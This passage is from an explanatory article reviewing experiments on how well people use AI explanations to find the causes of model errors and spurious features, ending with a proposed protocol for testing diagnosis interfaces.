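| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, first two experiments | Whether people saw the formula | Apartments and predictions | People who saw the formula corrected a large mistake less |
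| Chen and colleagues | Whether people saw the features' names | Predictions and explanations | Agreement of 70.6% without names, 54.3% with them |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Whether people received a warning about spurious signals | Models and explanations | With TCAV, the median rating of the spurious model fell from 3 to 2; with SmoothGrad, it stayed at 3 |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, fourth experiment | Whether a note pointed out the unusual apartment | Predictions and presentation of the model | The note removed most of the harm from seeing the formula |

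The first two rows suggest that people misidentify causes because of the explanations they are given. Differences between participants can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between concepts and counterfactuals. The two-feature chart supports the same conclusion without an experiment, since even a perfect reasoner couldn't identify the cause from it.

But a better explanation doesn't always help people find problems. The apartment formula was exact, yet people who saw it caught fewer mistakes than people who didn't. An accurate chart clearly showed the spike at age 38, but some data scientists still explained it away.

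The last three rows show that people respond differently to the same explanation when they know more or notice more. However, these experiments measured agreement with the AI, willingness to recommend a model, and estimates of a price, and none asked participants to name a cause. The evidence that people are at fault is therefore fairly strong for overlooking errors but much less direct for naming the wrong feature, where ambiguous and unfaithful explanations could account for many of the mistakes.

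## How should explanation interfaces be designed, given these results?

If people often name the wrong cause because the explanation they see fits several, designers can help most by ruling some of them out. A clearer chart won't always be enough, since some data scientists saw the spike at age 38 and explained it away. The table lists a possible remedy for each difficulty, with the evidence from experiments with people.

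| Difficulty | Possible remedy | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation fits several causes | State the cause in a sentence | Tested: it helped lay people diagnose robot failures with known causes |
| A chart doesn't show what would change the output | Let people edit a feature and see the new output | Proposed, with indirect evidence |
| Nobody suspects the right feature | Software finds and tests candidates, and people judge them | Partly tested: six students judged candidates |
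| A legitimate feature looks wrong | Show how the feature occurs in the data | Tested on legitimate features only |
| People stop thinking once they see the AI's answer | Ask for their own judgement first | Tested on decisions; proposed for naming causes |
| An elaborate explanation may add nothing | Compare it with a simple display or a fake explanation | Tested, with mixed results |

### Telling people the cause

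*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) tested the most direct remedy, using a simulated robot that carries an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The robot could fail for six reasons: the object might be out of reach, too close to other objects, hidden or missing, or the robot might be lost or have faulty motors.

Online workers first diagnosed six robot failures without help, from short animations and pictures of the final scene. They then diagnosed twelve more and suggested a remedy for each. When an object was hidden, for example, one group read only that the robot could not find it, while another also read that it was hidden from view. Two more groups read the same sentences plus the robot's last successful action, and a fifth group read no explanation. The researchers wanted novices, so they excluded ten of the 80 people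 they recruited because those ten had answered everything correctly in the first stage.

People who read the reason for the failure improved significantly more at naming the cause than people who read only the failed action (p = 0.014) or nothing (p = 0.0012). They also improved more at choosing a remedy than people who read nothing (p = 0.007). The two groups that read about the last successful action also did better than the group with no text, but they had read about the failed action too, so this comparison doesn't show that the extra detail helped.

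Giving the reason helped because it identified which of two possible causes had produced the failure. "Could not find the object", for example, could mean that the object was hidden or missing. The participants hardly had to diagnose anything, which is what a good interface should achieve. But the system has to know the cause already. In this study the researchers wrote the sentences themselves from a complete list of the causes they had simulated, and they leave unknown errors to future work.

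In a second study, a neural network wrote the sentences. The researchers trained it on 60 kitchen failures labeled with the correct explanations, then used it to explain failures in a simulated office. Ten trained versions of the network were right about 82% of the time on average, and the researchers showed people explanations from the best one. Among 41 participants, those who read its sentences improved significantly more at naming causes than those who read no explanations. They did about as well as people who read the researchers' own sentences, but with 12 to 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a fairly large difference. Their advantage over the group without explanations in choosing a remedy was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

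The network was poor at distinguishing objects that were too far away from objects that were too close to others. A user who reads the wrong explanation will probably try the wrong remedy, though Das and colleagues don't report separately how people did when the explanation was wrong. Users probably can't rely on their own confidence to notice the error. In an earlier experiment with 45 people, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020), in *Explainable AI for System Failures*, found that any explanation made people more confident that they had identified the failed action. But people who read the reason for the failure chose significantly better remedies than people who read only what had failed.

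At the bank, a sentence of this kind would work well for faults that engineers have already listed, such as a missing income figure. It could also work for the nurse, because the software can run the flip test itself and report, "Rejected because of less than one year in the present job. With five years, the model would approve." But the software can't report that the broker's forged payslips are the reason the model uses the postcode, because nobody has listed that fault.

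### Letting people test a guess

When a Shapley chart is consistent with two opposite rules, a loan officer who can edit the nurse's application can test them instead of guessing. She can change the postcode and the job in turn and see whether the decision changes.

Software that allows such edits is often called a what-if tool. The experiments on loans, birds and block animals didn't measure whether editing helps people name a cause. The counterfactual pictures of the coffee-making agent's world did help people, but the software had chosen what to change. The main argument for editing is therefore based on the definition of a feature-specific cause, because an edit directly shows people what they would have to infer from a chart.

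A badly designed editor could still mislead people, because it has the same limitations as the flip test. The editor should try several replacement values and flag edits that produce applicants who could not exist. It should also show how often the same edit flips other applicants' decisions, so that the officer doesn't mistake the cause of one rejection for a general pattern in the model's decisions.

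People may also test only the feature they already suspect, as one practitioner did with colour in the bird study. Software can avoid this by testing every small edit to the input. In the loan model that Chromik and colleagues used, any applicant has 10 possible single-feature edits and 41 two-feature edits. A computer can run all 51 almost instantly and list the ones that reverse the decision. The loan officer would then only have to decide which listed edits are realistic and whether the features involved are good reasons to reject somebody.

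A list of candidate causes is a simpler way to widen people's search. It may help because people rarely name a feature that hasn't occurred to them. General warnings helped practitioners in the bird study but did little for most testers in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues.

A list can also mislead people. If it names the hospital tag and a heat map happens to highlight the tag, this looks like confirmation, even though heat maps can highlight a tag that the model ignores. A longer list increases the risk. If the engineer checks ten candidates in a sound model, and each independently has a 5% chance of misleading her, the probability that she wrongly blames at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the true cause is missing from the list, she may also settle for the most plausible item on it.

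An interface could reduce these risks by asking the user what she suspects before showing her the list, and by including "something else" as an option. It could also show the result of an edit beside each candidate, so that she can judge it on more than plausibility. These suggestions follow from the difficulties above, but they need testing with people.

### Software finds the candidates, people judge them

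*UNMASK* describes software that does most of this search automatically for text classifiers. Its task of detecting toxic comments shows how the steps fit together:

1. A language model reads batches of training comments, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns, such as "contains a religious word". It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any comment. This produced 1,695 candidates.
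2. The software merges duplicates and repairs faulty code, which left 223 patterns. It then tests whether each pattern goes with one of the labels, first on part of the data and then on another part. After removing further overlap, it keeps the ten highest-scoring patterns.
3. It discards any pattern whose presence doesn't seem to affect the classifier's predictions on unedited comments.
4. A language model, GPT-4o, rewrites comments to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning that determines the label. A second language model checks the result, and the classifier scores both versions.

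The second step measures the association between a pattern and a label with an odds ratio:

OR = (odds of the label when the pattern is present) / (odds of the label when it is absent)

If 60 of 100 comments with a religious word are toxic, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If 200 of 1,000 comments without one are toxic, the odds are 0.25, so the odds ratio is 6. This describes the data and says nothing about the classifier, which is why the fourth step is necessary. There the software computes

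Δ*p* = *p*(label | edited text) − *p*(label | original text)

and counts the pattern as a cause if the average drop is more than three percentage points and statistically significant. This is close to the flip test, except that it measures a change in probability instead of a change of label.

A model may not rely on every pattern in its training data. *UNMASK* also tests two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, as classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns associated with these labels, the edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Someone who looked only at the training data would have concluded that both models relied on all ten.

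However, the model may well rely on one of the rejected patterns. Pairs with "always" or a similar word in the first sentence and "never" or a similar word in the second had the highest odds ratio, 10.0, but neither model passed the test for using this pattern. The paper concludes that a strong association doesn't guarantee reliance, which is true in general. But the reported average drop was 7.4 points, well beyond the threshold, so the pattern presumably failed the significance test. It occurred in only about 1% of contradictions, which left few texts to edit.

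For toxic comments, the edits confirmed all ten patterns in both models. Seven concern race, religion, sexual orientation or social issues such as racism, and few people would want a classifier to treat the mention of a religion as toxic. But another is the presence of derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 66.8 points, the largest drop of all. A moderator would probably see at once that an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic, and that if the edit removed the insult, the comment may have become less toxic.

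The software repairs the classifier without human review, though. It retrains the last layer on a balanced set of comments in which, for example, religious words are equally common in toxic and harmless comments. This raised BERT's accuracy on its lowest-scoring group from 59.0% to 71.8%, where a group combines a label with an identity that the comment mentions. The repair evidently worked despite the insults, but a person who reviewed the ten patterns first could have kept the legitimate one.

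It seems better to ask people to make this judgement than to find the patterns. The software can only test patterns that somebody can write as a simple rule, so it misses shortcuts that involve topic or style. An audit of 100 accepted edits found that only 94 kept the correct label, and an edit can change other properties of the text along with the pattern. When several patterns occur together, the software usually removes them all at once, so a drop may be partly caused by another pattern.

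### What happens when people mark the bad features

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, did ask people to judge the features. A concept bottleneck model scores an image for a set of concepts, then computes the label from those scores alone, so users can inspect everything the final step uses. The study tested two such models, one that represents concepts as image patches and one that uses words or phrases, such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak". Six computer-science graduate students marked the concepts that seemed spurious.

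The main task was to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in images where the background usually matched the type of bird. The table shows the percentage accuracy that Enouen and Galhotra report for each model on its worst group of images, such as waterbirds on land.

| Treatment | Image-patch model | Word model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 | 25.8 |
| Delete the marked concepts | 74.4 | 13.9 |
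| Delete them, then retrain as usual | 72.5 | 33.2 |
| Delete them, then retrain with the new method | 79.4 | 51.9 |

Deleting the concepts barely helped one model and seriously damaged the other. The word model used only 10 to 30 concepts, and the researchers suspect that it had relied on the background instead of useful concepts. After ordinary retraining, it relied on the background again through other concepts, with "water" and "bamboo" among the most important. The bank has the same problem when it deletes the postcode and its model uses the branch code instead.

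The new method prevents this by giving more weight to the training images that break the pattern. It makes a copy of the data in which it has shuffled the labels, then trains a classifier to estimate *η*, the probability that a given combination of label and marked concepts came from the shuffled copy. Each image receives the weight

*u* = *η* / (1 − *η*)

Suppose the data contain 45 waterbirds on water, 5 waterbirds on land, 45 landbirds on land and 5 landbirds on water. Shuffling the labels would give about 25 of each combination. For a waterbird on land, *η* is 25/(25 + 5), or 0.83, so its weight is 25/5, or 5. For a waterbird on water, the weight is 25/45, or 0.56. After weighting, each combination counts as 25 images, and the background no longer predicts the label. The method also pastes or blends the marked concepts into some of the low-weight images to make those concepts less reliable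 as clues.

The gains for the word model varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 16 points on the birds. The students also agreed less in their judgements of word concepts than of image patches. Their average agreement on word concepts was 51.4% for the birds and 44.8% for a second task with cats and dogs, compared with 97.9% and 82.4% on patches. A patch usually shows whether the model is using feathers or bamboo, while a concept like "greenness" could describe either. Designers should therefore show people examples of a feature as well as its name.

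The experiment made the judgement fairly easy. The students were told about the wolf classifier that relied on snow and that some of the listed words might be spurious. Each model also had a known shortcut, so the study can't show how many good concepts people would delete from a sound model. The students may not have been needed, either. When GPT-3.5, a language model that was already old, marked the word concepts instead, accuracy on the worst group of birds rose to 58.3%, at least as high as with the students' choices. Human judgement should matter more when the decision depends on policy, as when a bank decides whether it may use an applicant's age.

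### Features that only look wrong

A person who checks a model's features can mistakenly accept a bad feature or reject a good one. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied how to prevent the second mistake. In the Amazon reviews they used, "problems" was a sign of a positive review because people write "no more problems", and "fit" was a sign of a negative one because people mention fit mostly when a product doesn't fit.

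The researchers showed 300 people words of this kind from classifiers of product reviews. Participants judged whether each word was a positive or negative sign, described situations in which a reviewer might use it that way, and said whether the AI should treat it as strong evidence. Without any help, they judged the direction correctly in 50% of cases. In just 25% of cases, they judged it correctly and also said that the AI should use the word. People who review features by name alone would therefore throw away many useful ones.

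Five other groups had at least one of three tools. The first was a pie chart of how many training reviews with the word were positive and how many were negative. The second showed 25 reviews of each kind, and the third showed common phrases that contained the word, such as "without any problems". The pie chart alone made participants significantly more accurate on both judgements. But it didn't help them describe when reviewers would use the word, and they didn't find it more helpful or trustworthy than having no tool. Adding reviews or phrases to the chart gave the best results overall. None of the tools made participants more confident or significantly increased the effort they reported.

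These tools might be dangerous when a feature is spurious. Every word in the test was useful, so people were always right to say the AI should use it, and a tool that persuaded them to accept every word would have scored well. A pie chart for the harbour postcode would show that most applicants there had defaulted, which is why the model learned to use the postcode. The loan officer would have good reason to think the feature was legitimate. Seeing individual applications would help her more, since she might notice that the same broker had signed most of them.

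Qu and colleagues also found that a language model's estimates of which words would seem positive had a correlation of 0.91 with people's judgements. An interface could use such estimates to explain only the features that need it, so that reviewers don't have to read examples for the obvious ones.

### Asking for a judgement first

In one of the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who estimated each price before seeing the model's answer corrected its mistakes better than earlier participants had. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested asking for an estimate first, along with two related approaches. They asked 199 online workers to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictured meals with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of how much they would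 reduce carbohydrates and how similar they would taste.

Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one version of this design also noted when the AI was uncertain. Others had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or first give their own answer, which they could then revise. These three designs significantly reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions compared with the immediate explanations, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone.

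However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chooses an interface by user satisfaction may choose the wrong one. The benefit was also greater, on average, for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a prompt may do least for the users who most need it. It might make sense for the bank to ask for a prior judgement only on a sample of applications, or on those where an error would be costly.

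This experiment measured decisions about meals, not the diagnosis of errors. An interface could adapt it by asking the loan officer which feature she suspects and which edit would prove her wrong, before showing her any explanation. The second question matters because people can become attached to a guess once they write it down. We don't know whether this would help, but the test described below could tell us.

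### Comparing with something simpler

Before building an elaborate explanation, a designer should check whether something simpler works as well, as a sorted page of predictions nearly did for the block animals. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) made such a comparison with 320 lay people in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Participants saw a photograph, a classifier's label and its confidence, and judged whether the label was right. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw the three training photographs with the same label that the classifier treated as most similar. One type of heat map came from a program that finds the main object in a picture without using the classifier. The table shows the reported percentage of correct judgements.

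| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday ImageNet photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Heat map (Grad-CAM) | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Heat map (Extremal Perturbation) | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heat map unrelated to the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On the everyday photographs, people did significantly better with the training examples than with Grad-CAM or the unrelated map, and the three heat maps did not differ significantly. In a smaller study, 11 AI experts also did significantly better with the examples than with Grad-CAM. But on dog breeds, lay people did significantly worse with the examples or with one of the heat maps than with only the label and confidence. The nearest photographs all come from the breed the classifier chose, so they tend to resemble the dog even when the label is wrong. People who don't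 know the breeds may take that resemblance as proof that the label is right.

Even the best dog-breed score is poor, though this may not be clear from a single accuracy figure. Two thirds of the photographs prepared for each task had wrong labels, including some photographs that the researchers had altered to fool the classifier. If participants saw right and wrong labels in that proportion, a person who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, better than any group in the last column.

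Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, went further and gave one group explanations that contained no information. They asked 796 online workers to compare pairs of models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings. One model had trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. Participants had to choose the model that would be more accurate, which was always the New York model because the test listings were there. They saw bar charts of feature importance from SHAP or from one of two simple linear models (ridge and lasso), or bars of random length. The simpler version of the data had 19 numerical features, and the other added eight more, mostly categorical. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

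| Data | SHAP | Lasso | Ridge | Random bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical features only | 52.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 | 49.5 |
| With added features | 69.5 | 54.3 | 46.7 | 60.2 |
| Overall | 61.6 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 54.8 |

With the added features, people who saw random bars were right 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these participants chose the model with the smaller error on the displayed listing, despite instructions not to rely on it. That rule gives the right answer in five of the ten comparisons with numerical features and six of the ten with added features, which matches the two results for random bars almost exactly.

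SHAP's 69.5% is 19.5 percentage points better than a coin toss but only 9.3 points better than the random bars. On the numerical data, its advantage over the random bars is only 3.1 points. The number of features in the chart ranged from 1 to 19 and had no detectable effect, so this study gives designers no evidence of overload. However, participants were choosing the better of two models, which is a different task from finding out why one of them made a mistake.

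### A test for interfaces that support diagnosis

An interface meant to help people find the causes of a model's failures needs to be tested on failures with known causes, including some that people don't expect. The following protocol is a proposal that combines controls from the experiments above.

1. Train several models for the same task, each with a different planted cause, and one sound model. Change the planted feature in many inputs to confirm that each defective model uses it and that the sound one doesn't. Include a model with moderate reliance, since real defects need not be extreme.
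2. Choose individual errors and run the flip test on each, so that the cause of every error is known. Some errors should come from features other than the planted one, or participants could give the same answer every time.
3. Assign people at random to a model and a display. One group sees predictions only, for the same cases and with the same time available. A second sees a fake explanation in the same format, and a third uses the new interface.
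4. Tell half of each group about some possible causes, and leave the planted one off the list for half of these people. The rest receive no warning.
5. Ask whether the model is defective, and then ask people to name the cause of a particular error in their own words. Only after that should they choose, from a list of edits, the one that would correct it.
6. Report misses and false alarms separately. A miss is a planted cause that the person doesn't name, and a false alarm is a defect that she reports in the sound model.

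A study needs about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share who name the planted cause. Many of the studies of clinicians and developers had fewer than twenty people in total.

Invented results show why the sixth step matters.

| Display | Named the planted cause | Reported a defect in the sound model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 40% | 10% |
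| New interface | 70% | 50% |

A study that included only defective models would call the new interface a clear success. But suppose that a company checks 100 models and ten are defective. With the new interface, its testers would find seven of the ten and wrongly accuse 45 of the sound ones. With predictions only, they would find four and wrongly accuse nine. A standard measure of how well people tell the two kinds of model apart is

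*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the share who name the planted cause, *F* is the share of false alarms, and *z* converts a share into the corresponding point on a normal curve. It is 1.03 for predictions only and 0.52 for the new interface. The interface has mostly made people readier to accuse a model, as the influential training images did when they lowered testers' ratings of the sound and spurious models alike.

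That could still be worthwhile if a missed defect might harm patients and a false alarm takes an engineer ten minutes to rule out with an editing tool. It would probably be a mistake for a bank that withdraws a model after every alarm.
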